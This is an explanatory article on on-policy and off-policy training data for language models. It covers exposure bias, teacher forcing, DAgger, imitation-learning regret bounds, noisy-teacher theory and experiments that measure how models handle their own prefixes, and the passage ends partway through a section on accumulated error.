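# On-policy and off-policy training data for language models

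## How language models are trained and how they generate text

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train the network on a very large amount of general text (pre-training), then adapt it to following instructions, solving mathematics problems or other work (post-training). At both stages, the network learns from sequences of tokens. Off-policy data are sequences from a source other than the current model, such as a person, a stronger model or an older version of the same model. On-policy data are sequences that the current model has just generated and that a teacher model, a judge or a checking program then evaluates.

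Developers widely use both kinds of data. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, s1 and OpenThinker among the reasoning-model projects that trained on a teacher's text, and Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among those that had the student write text and a teacher score it. The first method takes less compute because developers can collect the text once and reuse it. The argument for the second starts with a difference between how a language model learns and how people use it.

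### One token at a time

Call the prompt *x* and the output *y*, with tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T. The model's probability for the whole output is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position *t*. The formula is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any distribution over texts. The prefix is the prompt together with the tokens so far. Much of the other vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prefix as a state, the next token as an action, and the model as a policy, a rule that gives probabilities for actions in each state. A rollout is a complete output sampled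 from the model.

Take the prompt "Work out 3 × 14 + 2 × 9" and a textbook solution in four steps:

1. Do the multiplications first.
2. 3 × 14 = 42.
3. 2 × 9 = 18.
4. 42 + 18 = 60.

The standard way to train on this solution is teacher forcing. At the start of step 4 the network receives the prompt and steps 1 to 3 exactly as the textbook has them, and the training program looks up the probability that the network gives to the textbook's next token, "42" (counting each number as one token). It does the same at every other position, adds up the negative logarithms, and adjusts the weights to make the sum smaller:

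$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The prefix at step 3 again comes from the textbook, so what the network would have written at step 2 has no effect. Ronald Williams and David Zipser introduced the term "teacher forcing" in 1989 for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. Teacher forcing also lets a modern network process every position of the solution in parallel, because all the prefixes exist in advance. The network can't do this with prefixes it writes itself, because choosing each token requires the tokens before it, as *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out.

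When the model generates text, it has no training text to supply the tokens. It samples a token, appends it to the prefix, and repeats until it produces an end marker. Suppose it writes 52 instead of 42 at step 2, and no training text contains that mistake.

| | Prefix at the start of step 4, after the prompt |
|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Do the multiplications first. 3 × 14 = 42. 2 × 9 = 18. |
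| Generation after the slip | Do the multiplications first. 3 × 14 = 52. 2 × 9 = 18. |

The network still returns probabilities for the second prefix, and they may be sensible, since it has learned from many similar prefixes. But no training example has shown what should follow this one. The continuation "52 + 18 = 70" is consistent with the prefix, but it carries the earlier error into the answer. "Wait, 3 × 14 is 42" would be more useful, but a textbook without the mistake has no reason to include that correction.

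### Exposure bias

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, June 2015) described this discrepancy and warned that early mistakes could lead to later ones, but did not name it. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, November 2015) gave it the name "exposure bias", meaning that a model in training sees only text from the data, never its own predictions. The paper traced the remedy, letting a model use its own predictions during training, to a 2009 algorithm called SEARN and to 2011 work by Ross and colleagues on imitation learning, in which a machine learns by copying an expert.

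Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, where a language model predicts each token from a prefix of reference text, and generation, where it predicts from a prefix it wrote itself. The training procedure causes this mismatch, which would disappear if the same network learned from its own prefixes. The mismatch may or may not be harmful.

A model trained only with correct earlier outputs as input can do worse when it has to rely on its own. Bengio and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to label each short frame of a speech recording from the sound and the true labels of earlier frames. It mislabelled 15.0% of frames when given the true earlier labels and 46.0% when it had to use its own. A second network, trained with only its own earlier labels as input, mislabelled 34.6% and 35.8% respectively. The tests with true labels used validation recordings and the others used test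 recordings, but that can hardly account for a gap of 31 points. Neighbouring frames usually share a label, and Bengio and colleagues suspected that the first network had learned to rely on the previous label at the expense of the sound. The experiment is poor evidence about the size of the effect in a large language model today, because ordinary prose doesn't repeat itself in this way.

### Three choices that are easy to confuse

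The obvious fix is to train on the second prefix as well as the first, but then the network needs a target for what to write next. Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed, replaces some tokens of the reference prefix with the model's own but keeps the reference's next token as the target. In the arithmetic example, the network would see "3 × 14 = 52. 2 × 9 = 18." and still have to produce "42", with no explanation. Ranzato and colleagues made the same criticism using a different example. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the method trains the model to write "walk" a second time.

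The results on image captions are consistent with the complaint but do not prove it. Mixing in a moderate share of the model's own tokens raised BLEU-4, a score for overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6, but using only the model's own tokens throughout training lowered it to 11.2. Bengio and colleagues attributed the drop to the difficulty of learning from the output of a model early in its training. Targets that no longer fit the prefix may also have contributed.

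Changing who writes the prefix is therefore one decision, and changing who supplies the target is another. There is also a third, how to measure the gap between the student's probabilities and the target. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, study distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, with a loss that has a separate slot for each decision:

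$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \rho}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S^\theta,\, \pi_T\big) \text{ at } y_{<t}\right]$$

Here, ρ is the source of the sequences, $\pi_T$ is the teacher that supplies the target probabilities, and *D* measures the gap between these and the student's probabilities $\pi_S^\theta$, averaged over the *T* positions of the output. Distillation is off-policy when ρ is the teacher and on-policy when ρ is the current student, and the rest of the formula can stay the same.

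Most post-training methods fit this scheme. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues teacher forcing on a fixed set of prompts and answers. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model, using either text sampled from the teacher or the teacher's next-token probabilities. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) samples answers from the model and rewards those that pass an automatic check. Preference training takes two answers to the same prompt, one judged better than the other, and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Its best-known form is direct preference optimization (DPO).

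| Method | Who writes the prefixes | Who supplies the target | How the loss compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | A person | The same text, one token at a time | Log-probability of the written token |
| Distillation on teacher outputs | The teacher | The teacher, as text or as probabilities | Log-probability of the teacher's token, or usually forward KL |
| On-policy distillation (OPD) | The current student | The teacher, at every prefix the student wrote | Usually reverse KL |
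| RLVR | The current student | An automatic check on the finished answer | No second distribution; the reward moves the probability of the rollout |
| Preference training, standard DPO | A fixed collection, often from other models | A person or a scoring model that ranks two answers | Probability of the better answer against the worse, relative to a reference model |
| Preference training on fresh samples | The current student | Usually a scoring model | The same as in standard DPO |

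Forward and reverse KL both measure the gap between teacher and student probabilities. Forward KL averages it over the teacher's tokens, and reverse KL averages it over the student's.

The methods also differ in how much they reveal about an error. In the arithmetic example, the final answer is 70 instead of 60, so an RLVR check gives the whole rollout the same bad mark. A teacher in on-policy distillation gives a probability for each token, so "52" should score badly, while "70" may score well because it follows correctly from the line before it. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows this pattern in a real rollout, where the teacher penalised the phrases that led the student to a wrong final answer but not the answer itself.

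The last two rows of the table differ only in where the answers come from. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this difference by using the same preference loss with answers from either a fixed dataset or the current model.

Many comparisons are not this clean. SFT and RLVR differ in every column, and Piskorz and colleagues point out that they also differ in feedback density and optimisation, so an advantage for RLVR may not come from its on-policy data. Distillation has the same problem because teacher prefixes are usually paired with forward KL and student prefixes with reverse KL. Each pairing follows from a KL measure over whole outputs, but at the level of single tokens, either prefix source can be used with either KL direction. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao and colleagues test all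 four combinations and find that each gives a usable loss. One of the less familiar combinations, student prefixes with forward KL, closely resembles DAgger (Ross and colleagues, 2011), in which the learner acts and the expert then labels the situations it reached.

### A matter of degree

Strictly, a sequence is either on-policy or off-policy, and it is on-policy if the current version of the student sampled it. In practice, some off-policy sources are closer to the student than others. The usual order, from farthest to closest, is human text, text from a teacher, text from an older version of the student, and text from the current student. Piskorz and colleagues blend the teacher's and student's probabilities during generation, which lets them vary the source continuously between the two models.

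Text generated by an earlier version of the student can be called semi-on-policy data. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, sample rollouts once from the student before training and reuse them throughout. At each step they recompute the current student's probabilities on those rollouts, so the training signal keeps changing even though the text stays the same. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that new scores on old text refresh the supervision without refreshing the prefixes. For example, once the student has learned that 3 × 14 is 42, a stored rollout with the mistaken 52 trains it on a situation it now seldom reaches.

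The probability a model assigns to a text is a rough measure of how close the text is to what the model would write. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that, on 2,000 prompts, several models each assigned higher probabilities to their own answers than to answers from elsewhere. A related measure is entropy, the spread of the next-token probabilities. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model had markedly lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text, while the base model, which had not yet been instruction-tuned, showed almost no difference. These measures show only that a model's own text is in some sense familiar to it, not that the model continues that text any better.

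"On-policy" is also relative to a particular model. The prefix with 52 in it is on-policy for the student that wrote it and off-policy for a teacher that would almost never write it, yet on-policy distillation relies on the teacher's probabilities at that point. *O$^2$PD* (2026) describes a test of this on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, with a student that solved 73.8% of them alone and a teacher that solved 85.8%. The student did better when it continued longer openings written by the teacher, while the teacher did worse when it continued longer openings written by the student. Part of the teacher's decline may come from inheriting the student's mistakes, which would hinder any solver, even one familiar with the text.

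### Online and offline

The terms "offline" and "online" are often confused with "off-policy" and "on-policy." Offline training uses a dataset that is complete before training starts, while online training gathers new samples as it goes. These terms describe when the data was collected, whereas on-policy and off-policy describe whether the model being trained generated it. A fixed set of rollouts from the initial student is offline, but it is exactly on-policy for the first update and becomes less so as the student changes. Answers requested from a teacher every hour during training would be online but still off-policy.

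Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, distinguish online from on-policy learning in preference training by *F*, the number of times developers collect new preference data during *T* training steps. Training is offline if *F* = 1 and online if *F* is greater than 1, but it is on-policy only if *F* = *T*, with new data at every step. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, use a similar measure, *s*, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the samples. Their offline setting is *s* = ∞, and their fully online setting, *s* = 1, is what Xu and colleagues call on-policy. Tang and colleagues also use "online" for answers sampled from the current model. When a paper credits a gain to online training, readers therefore need to know how many updates old the samples were.

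## Why errors could compound, and when theory says they do not

If a language model writes 52 instead of 42, the error may affect only that token, or it may spoil everything that follows. How much exposure bias can matter depends largely on which of these happens. Robotics researchers faced this question before it became pressing for language models, because a self-driving car that drifts slightly out of its lane encounters views that are missing from recordings of careful human drivers. These researchers worked on imitation learning, in which the learner sees the expert's decisions but no reward.

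Text generation fits the definitions of imitation learning exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats prefixes as states and tokens as actions, with an environment that only appends each token to the prefix. The expert is the person or teacher model that wrote the training text, and the learner is the student model. Teacher forcing is then behaviour cloning, the simplest imitation learning method, which trains the learner to predict the expert's action in states the expert visited. The horizon is the length of the output, *T* (*H* in more recent papers).

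### From one mistake to T²ε

Suppose for now that the expert has exactly one choice of token at each prefix. Every step costs something between 0 and 1, and the learner's regret is its expected total cost, $J(\hat\pi)$, minus the expert's, $J(\pi^*)$. Write *e*_t for the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at step *t* when the expert wrote the prefix, and ε for the average of these chances over all *T* steps. A developer can measure ε on held-out text. What happens when the learner writes alone takes three steps to work out:

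1. Until its first disagreement, the learner has written exactly what the expert would have written, so the measured error rates still apply. The chance that the first disagreement falls at step *t* is at most *e*_t.
2. After that, the prefix is one the expert didn't write, and ε gives no information about the learner's accuracy there. At worst the learner pays 1 at step *t* and at every later step, which makes *T* − *t* + 1.
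3. Multiplying and adding gives the bound:

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, introduced this quadratic bound. If a mistake instead costs only its own step, and the learner is as accurate afterwards as before, the total is *T*ε. (It can be lower still, since some disagreements are harmless, such as a synonym.)

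With *T* = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the two figures are 1 and 1,000 wrong tokens per sequence. A held-out error of 0.001 is compatible with both. The figure of 1,000 requires an unusual case in which the learner gets the first token of every sequence wrong, gets the other 999 right on the expert's prefixes, and never recovers from its first error. If every token instead has the same 0.001 chance of being wrong, 63% of sequences contain an error, and an average of about 368 tokens per sequence, across all sequences, fall at or after the first error.

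Quadratic growth can still occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a formula that Kääriäinen derived in 2006 for a sequence-prediction problem. The formula gives about 284 expected mistakes for these values. It matches a sequence of binary outputs in which a slip makes every later output wrong until another slip happens to make the outputs correct again.

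### DAgger and recoverability

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the expert's advice on the learner's own prefixes in a loop:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first learner on the recording.
2. Let the current learner do the task alone, and store every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
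4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the learner that does best in validation.

In the arithmetic example, the student writes "3 × 14 = 52" and the teacher supplies the next token for a prefix containing the 52. DAgger keeps all its data, so in later rounds most of its dataset is semi-on-policy. An optional setting lets the expert take some actions during step 2, because an early learner reaches many states that a better one never will. Ross and colleagues found that the plain version, with the expert in control only in the first round, often worked best.

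The guarantee depends on recoverability, *u*, which is the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let ε′ be the learner's average rate of disagreement with the expert on prefixes the learner generated. If the learner handles the first *t* steps of a run and the expert handles the rest, raising *t* by one gives the learner one more decision. A disagreement at that step adds at most *u* to the expected total cost, because the expert finishes the run either way. Going from *t* = 0 (all expert) to *t* = *T* (all learner) takes *T* such changes, and the learner disagrees at an average rate of ε′ across them, so the regret is at most *uT*ε′.

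If the expert can recover from any mistake with a loss of *u* = 5, the bound for 1,000 steps at an error rate of 0.001 is 5. If the expert cannot recover from some mistakes, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic in *T* again. When a teacher responds to "3 × 14 = 52" with "Wait, 3 × 14 is 42", *u* is only a few tokens. If the teacher instead continues from the wrong value to 70, the student does not learn to recover, however many of its prefixes the teacher annotates.

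Because ε and ε′ are different numbers, comparing *T*²ε with *uT*ε′ does not directly show the benefit of on-policy data. The expert may be much harder to match on the learner's own untidy prefixes, and it may give poor advice on text it would never have written. A learner can also disagree little with the expert and still perform badly. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe a learner driving near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert holds the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate, so DAgger may come to favour driving off. Their alternative, AggreVaTe, interrupts the learner at a random moment, tries an action, lets the expert finish, and trains on the resulting cost. This requires a full expert continuation for each training example, whereas DAgger gets a label at every step.

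### Counting sequences instead of tokens

The standard conclusion from this work was that behaviour cloning suffers quadratically in the horizon and that querying the expert on the learner's own states can fix it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap came from the analysis. Let Π be the set of policies that the learner can represent, |Π| their number, *n* the number of expert sequences in the training data, *R* the most reward that a whole sequence can earn, and δ an allowed chance of failure. Regret now means lost reward. If Π contains the expert and the expert is deterministic, then training with the logarithmic loss, the ordinary loss of teacher forcing, gives

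$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. *T* does not appear. For problems marked right or wrong, *R* is 1, and 1,000-token solutions need no more training examples than 100-token solutions, provided the same Π covers both. (Similar bounds hold for infinite sets of policies, with a measure of complexity in place of log |Π|.)

The table compares the bounds, leaving out constants and writing *C* for the logarithm.

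| Method and analysis | Each step can earn up to 1 | The whole sequence can earn up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, older analysis | *T*²*C*/*n* | *TC*/*n* |
| DAgger | *uTC*/*n* | *uTC*/*n*, with *u* at most 1 |
| Behaviour cloning with log loss, new analysis | *TC*/*n* | *C*/*n* |

The older argument chains two correct bounds. The average error per token is at most about *C*/*n*, and the regret is at most *RT* times that average. Foster and colleagues point out that neither bound can be improved by itself, but the two are tight in different situations, so chaining them gives a looser bound on the regret than necessary.

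Suppose one sequence in *n* leads somewhere the training data never covered, and the learner gets every token there wrong. Its average error is 1/*n*, and it fails on only one sequence in *n*, so multiplying by *T* counts the same failed sequence *T* times. The multiplication is right only if the mistakes are spread thinly, about one per sequence, so that many sequences contain one. In that case the training data contain many counterexamples. A learner that gets the first token of every sequence wrong, as the figure of 1,000 required, conflicts with the first training example, and if Π contains the expert, the learner has a better candidate to choose.

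The new proof therefore works with the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert anywhere in a sequence. Regret is at most *R* times this chance. The chance is the same whether the expert or the learner writes the prefixes, because the two texts are identical up to the first disagreement, so the mismatch behind exposure bias does not enter the calculation. The log losses on the tokens add up to the negative log-probability of the entire sequence. Minimising their sum is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation over whole sequences, and standard statistical theory gives its rate of convergence.

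For a teacher that samples its tokens, and so is not deterministic, Foster and colleagues prove a slower rate. Regret shrinks like 1/√*n*, but it still does not depend on *T* when the total reward has a fixed limit. They also prove that no algorithm can do better on every task. Even with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and an easily repaired mistake, there are tasks on which every algorithm, online or offline, has regret of order *T*/*n* when each step carries reward. DAgger keeps an advantage when the learner has separate parameters for each time step, because log |Π| then grows with *T*, but a transformer uses the same parameters at every position.

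The experiments by Foster and colleagues support the theory most clearly outside language. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, regret stayed flat or fell as the horizon grew from 50 to 500 steps. Regret did rise with length in the one language-like task, where a small transformer had to close sequences of brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the task getting harder, which requires a richer Π, and show that the size of the expert's weights also grew with length. This explanation is plausible, though weight size is only a rough proxy for complexity. It also makes the theorem less reassuring in practice, because longer reasoning problems are usually harder.

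### When the student cannot copy the teacher

If longer sequences are not enough to favour on-policy data, one reason for its successes may be that Π does not contain the expert, as the theory assumes it does. A small student usually can't reproduce a large teacher exactly, and no model reproduces all the people who wrote its training text.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that this matters a great deal in the worst case. They measure the gap between student and teacher over whole sequences, using the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Even if some student in Π has a gap of only *g*, log-loss training can settle on one whose gap is of order *gT*. With *g* = 0.001 and *T* = 1,000, *gT* is 1, which makes the guarantee useless.

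A student could match the teacher perfectly except on one prompt in a thousand, where it gives each of the teacher's tokens a low probability. Summed over 1,000 tokens, the loss on those rare prompts is high enough to make the average loss across all prompts large. Another student that is slightly wrong on every prompt can have a lower average loss, even though its writing is much further from the teacher's.

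The theory doesn't quite make this an argument for on-policy training. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the teacher's own sequences already contain enough information to keep the gap within a constant factor of *g*. The method that achieves this compares candidate students by the ratio of their probabilities for entire sequences, which requires an impractical search. For a simplified class of language models, they show that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor close to constant, given a standard assumption from cryptography. They also prove that the factor must grow with *T* for any method that fits one position after another using the teacher's choices up to that point. This covers at least one online algorithm from the DAgger family. But this result is weak evidence against on-policy distillation, because the proof gives each position its own parameters and uses a *g* of 2^−*T*,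 which is far too small to matter in practice.

Some constructed cases do favour on-policy data. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern and its second move is a simple correction. A learner that has only recordings of the expert must learn the complicated pattern, and it needs more data as the pattern gets more complex. DAgger can play the first move badly and learn the correction from a few episodes. On-policy data helps here because correcting a mistake can be easier to learn than avoiding it. The advantage doesn't depend on sequence length, since the task has only two steps.

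Feedback about long-term value can help too. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 result by Viano and colleagues, which shows that an on-policy learner can efficiently match the expert's return even if it cannot represent the expert's policy, as long as it can represent the value of the expert's actions. Ordinary on-policy distillation gives the student a different kind of feedback, next-token probabilities.

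A capable expert can also mislead a weak learner, even when training uses states the learner reaches itself. In another driving example from Ross and Bagnell, the expert takes a short, narrow road between two cliffs, while the learner can only manage a longer, safer route. Training the learner to prefer actions after which the expert would do well steers it onto the narrow road, because the expert could drive there safely. Similarly, a small student might start a compact proof that only the teacher can finish.

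### When the teacher makes mistakes

Size can't explain everything, because on-policy distillation also beats SFT when teacher and student share an architecture. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (June 2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, propose a different explanation. Their student wants to match an ideal expert π\* but can only consult a noisy version of it:

$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu$$

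At each token, with probability η, the teacher draws from a noise distribution ν instead. The noise could represent typos in human text, or the occasional errors of a teacher that is nearly always right but has to sample its output.

In offline data, the noise gets into the prefixes. A *T*-token sequence has no noise with probability (1 − η)^*T*, and once a wrong token appears, every later token follows a prefix that the ideal expert might never have produced. The few sequences without noise can therefore be the only ones that show how the ideal expert ends a long solution. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the data needed can grow like (1 − η)^−(*T*+2), even if the learner knows η and ν exactly, and that no offline algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. With η = 0.01, the factor is about 2.8 at *T* = 100 and about 24,000 at *T* = 1,000.

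On-policy queries keep the teacher's noise out of the prefixes. The student writes the text and queries the teacher for a token at each position. The teacher's answers never enter the text, so a wrong answer corrupts one label but no later prefix. Sriraman and colleagues used this idea in an algorithm called NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning). It keeps a weight on every candidate policy, rolls out the weighted mixture, and raises the weight of candidates that predicted the noisy teacher's answers well. The number of rounds it needs is polynomial in *T*, growing with *T*².

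At η = 0.01 and *T* = 1,000, the general guarantees do not yet favour on-policy data, because *T*² is a million, well above 24,000. Ignoring constants and the dependence on target accuracy, the curves cross at around 1,450 tokens. The case for on-policy data is much stronger when the ideal expert is deterministic. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in that case, the amount of data needed by a variant of NAIL does not grow with *T*, even if η and ν are unknown, provided the noise isn't too frequent or too concentrated on one token. The exponential lower bound for offline learning still applies to deterministic experts.

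### The modular-addition and GSM8K experiments

The experiments use a simpler form of NAIL that drops the weights and trains by gradient descent. Its only difference from ordinary on-policy distillation is that the student generates its rollouts greedily, always taking its most likely token, instead of sampling. Each method has a forward-KL and a reverse-KL version.

Sriraman and colleagues first trained a one-layer transformer to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the running total at each step. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit with probability 0.2, and once a total was wrong, all later totals were random. Only about 0.3% of the offline examples had no errors. Both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. SFT and both versions of ordinary on-policy distillation learned nothing from the noisy teacher, although SFT learned fastest when the teacher was clean.

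Ordinary on-policy distillation failed here because the student's sampled rollouts contained errors, and the teacher in this set-up answers at random after any wrong total, including one that the student wrote. The teacher did this even at η = 0, where the forward-KL version of ordinary on-policy distillation stayed near chance. The prefixes therefore had to be good as well as written by the student. Slightly random rollouts still worked, but high sampling temperatures did substantial harm. The teacher's behavior is a deliberate worst case, and a teacher able to recover from errors would presumably narrow the differences. In some runs with shorter sums and less noise, the noise even helped SFT, perhaps because it exposed the student to imperfect prefixes.

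The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with Google's Gemma 3 1B as the teacher and the 270M version as the student. The teacher solved 59.89% of the problems when sampled at temperature 1, and the student solved 9.09% before training. All the on-policy methods clearly beat SFT, and the forward-KL versions reached roughly 40%. This supports on-policy training but not the noise theory in particular, because the student is much smaller than the teacher. The methods trained on the same 400,000 prompts but used different amounts of compute. An on-policy run took about 24 hours and an SFT run about 3, a difference that Sriraman and colleagues attribute to their hardware and an unoptimised implementation.

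For the noisy condition, they raised the teacher's temperature to 4, at which it solved nothing and often produced random characters. SFT and ordinary on-policy distillation ended at or near zero. The main text reports progress only for the reverse-KL version of NAIL, while the appendix reports that both versions improved on the untrained student. Either way, a teacher that never gets an answer right is very different from one that makes occasional mistakes, so this is weak evidence about distillation as developers practise it.

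### Whether language models meet the assumptions

| Result | What it assumes | Whether language models fit |
|---|---|---|
| *T*²ε bound, Ross and Bagnell | Only that each step's cost lies between 0 and 1 | Yes, but reaching the bound takes early mistakes and no recovery |
| *uT*ε′ bound for DAgger, Ross and colleagues | For a small bound: cheap recovery by the expert, and a learner that can match its advice | Depends on the teacher and the task |
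| No growth with *T*, Foster and colleagues | Π contains the expert; total reward has a fixed limit; log \|Π\| does not grow with *T* | A limit on reward is natural for graded answers; the other two are doubtful for small students and for harder, longer problems |
| Gap that can grow with *T*, Rohatgi and colleagues | Π does not contain the expert | Usual when the student is smaller; how often the bad cases arise is unknown |
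| Exponential cost offline, Sriraman and colleagues | An ideal expert behind the noise; the same noise rate at every token | Only loosely: real mistakes cluster at hard steps, and some teachers correct them |

The assumption that the teacher can recover from the student's errors has the most direct evidence so far, and that evidence is mixed. In the MATH500 test described earlier, the teacher scored lower when it continued from longer openings written by the student. At least some of the student's errors therefore did lasting harm even after the teacher took over, which makes *u* larger than the optimistic version of the DAgger argument requires. On the other hand, if a teacher notices its own errors, its offline text contains useful examples of recovery, and the exponential lower bound applies to cases where such examples don't help.

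The guarantee of Foster and colleagues still applies when training is imperfect, but it depends on the excess loss per sequence, while developers usually look at loss per token. An excess of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.1 over 100 tokens and 1 over 1,000 tokens. At 1, the bound no longer rules out the student losing the entire reward. A model whose per-token loss levels off slightly above the best achievable value can therefore become less reliable as its outputs get longer, without contradicting the theorem. Whether its error rate also rises after a mistake is a separate question that only measurements on real models can answer.

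## How to test whether a model is thrown off by its own output

A model can become less accurate towards the end of a long answer for reasons other than exposure bias. The later steps may be harder, or the model may handle long contexts poorly. A proper test holds these things constant and changes only the prefix. Experiments from 2019 to 2022 did this with models that are tiny by current standards, and their results conflicted on whether exposure bias was a serious problem. Newer experiments use far stronger models, but most plant mistakes, which measures something slightly different from the effect of the model's own output.

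### Swapping the prefix

The most direct design gives a model the same prompt followed by either a human-written prefix or one the model wrote itself, then compares the continuations. If the model is thrown off by its own text, it should write better after the human prefix, and the advantage should grow with the length of the prefix. He, Zhang and colleagues ran this test on a 16-layer transformer (*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, 2019). They trained it on half of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the other half for comparison. Each trial had a 20-token prompt, a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens and 20 tokens of new text. Their measure, EB-M, divides the score of continuations after human prefixes by the score after the model's own prefixes, so a value above 1 indicates exposure bias.

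With BLEU as the score, EB-M stayed between 0.998 and 1.003. With four other measures of quality and diversity, it stayed below 1.01 and showed no clear rise with prefix length. Shuffling the words of the human prefix raised the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.10, so the test could detect damage.

EB-M has a blind spot, because a fluent continuation on the wrong subject can still score well. He and colleagues therefore defined EB-C, which compares next-token probabilities:

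$$\text{EB-C} = \frac{\text{average gap between model and true probabilities after the model's own prefixes}}{\text{average gap between model and true probabilities after true prefixes}}$$

Because the true probabilities for Wikipedia text are unknown, the researchers treated a 16-layer model as the truth and trained a 4-layer model on text sampled from it. EB-C was between 1.00 and 1.03, compared with almost 1.9 for shuffled prefixes. Human ratings also showed a small effect. On a scale of 0 to 5, raters scored the quality of continuations at 3.74 after 20-token prefixes from human text and 3.72 after prefixes of the same length from the model's text. The difference in consistency with the prefix was larger, about 3%, but part of it may be because it is harder to be consistent with a worse prefix.

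EB-C is large when a model overproduces the prefixes after which it predicts badly. For example, suppose that every sentence has two words, and that half of all true sentences begin with A and half with B. The model's probabilities for the second word are off by 0.4 after A and exact after B, but it begins 90% of its own sentences with A. Its average gap is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 on its own prefixes and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 on true ones, so EB-C, the ratio of the two, is 1.8. He et al. argue that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model. If it predicts better after B, it has probably seen more sentences that begin with B, and it should then write B more often. This argument is good for common prefixes but weaker for long outputs, where a model can be fairly likely to write an error, such as "3 × 14 = 52", that never appears in the data.

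They also found that the model recovered from a shuffled prefix. The more text it wrote after the prefix before the measurement began, the smaller the damage was.

A model can have a low ratio and still write poorly. A model that ignored its prefix entirely would pass the test, and ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without teacher forcing, mostly scored below 1 on EB-C even though its text was worse overall. The effect of an error also depends on the task. A wrong date in an encyclopaedia article rarely makes the next sentence less fluent, but a wrong product in a calculation can ruin the answer. The result is therefore good evidence about small models writing open-ended prose, but little evidence about mathematics or code.

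A variant that takes less compute measures the model's loss on the reference text given context the model generated itself. *MemDLM* (2026) does this for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes, and reports that the ratio of this loss to the loss given clean context rises steeply in a standard model. As in scheduled sampling, the reference may no longer fit the model's own text, so the loss can rise even if the model continues sensibly.

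### Excess accumulated error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with a very similar quantity. They compare the model with an oracle, an ideal writer whose next-token probabilities count as correct. The gap at each prefix is the forward KL from oracle to model. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the average gap per token over the first *l* positions when the oracle wrote the prefixes, and $R_l$ the sum of the gaps over those positions when the model wrote them. Then

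$$\text{AccErr}(l) = \frac{R_l}{\varepsilon_l}, \qquad \%\text{ExAccErr}(l) = 100 \cdot \frac{R_l - l\,\varepsilon_l}{l\,\varepsilon_l}$$

If the gap averages 0.5 per token on the oracle's prefixes and 0.7 on the model's, then over 100 tokens $R_l$ is 70 instead of 50. AccErr is 70/0.5 = 140. It would be 100 if errors did not accumulate, so the excess is 40%.

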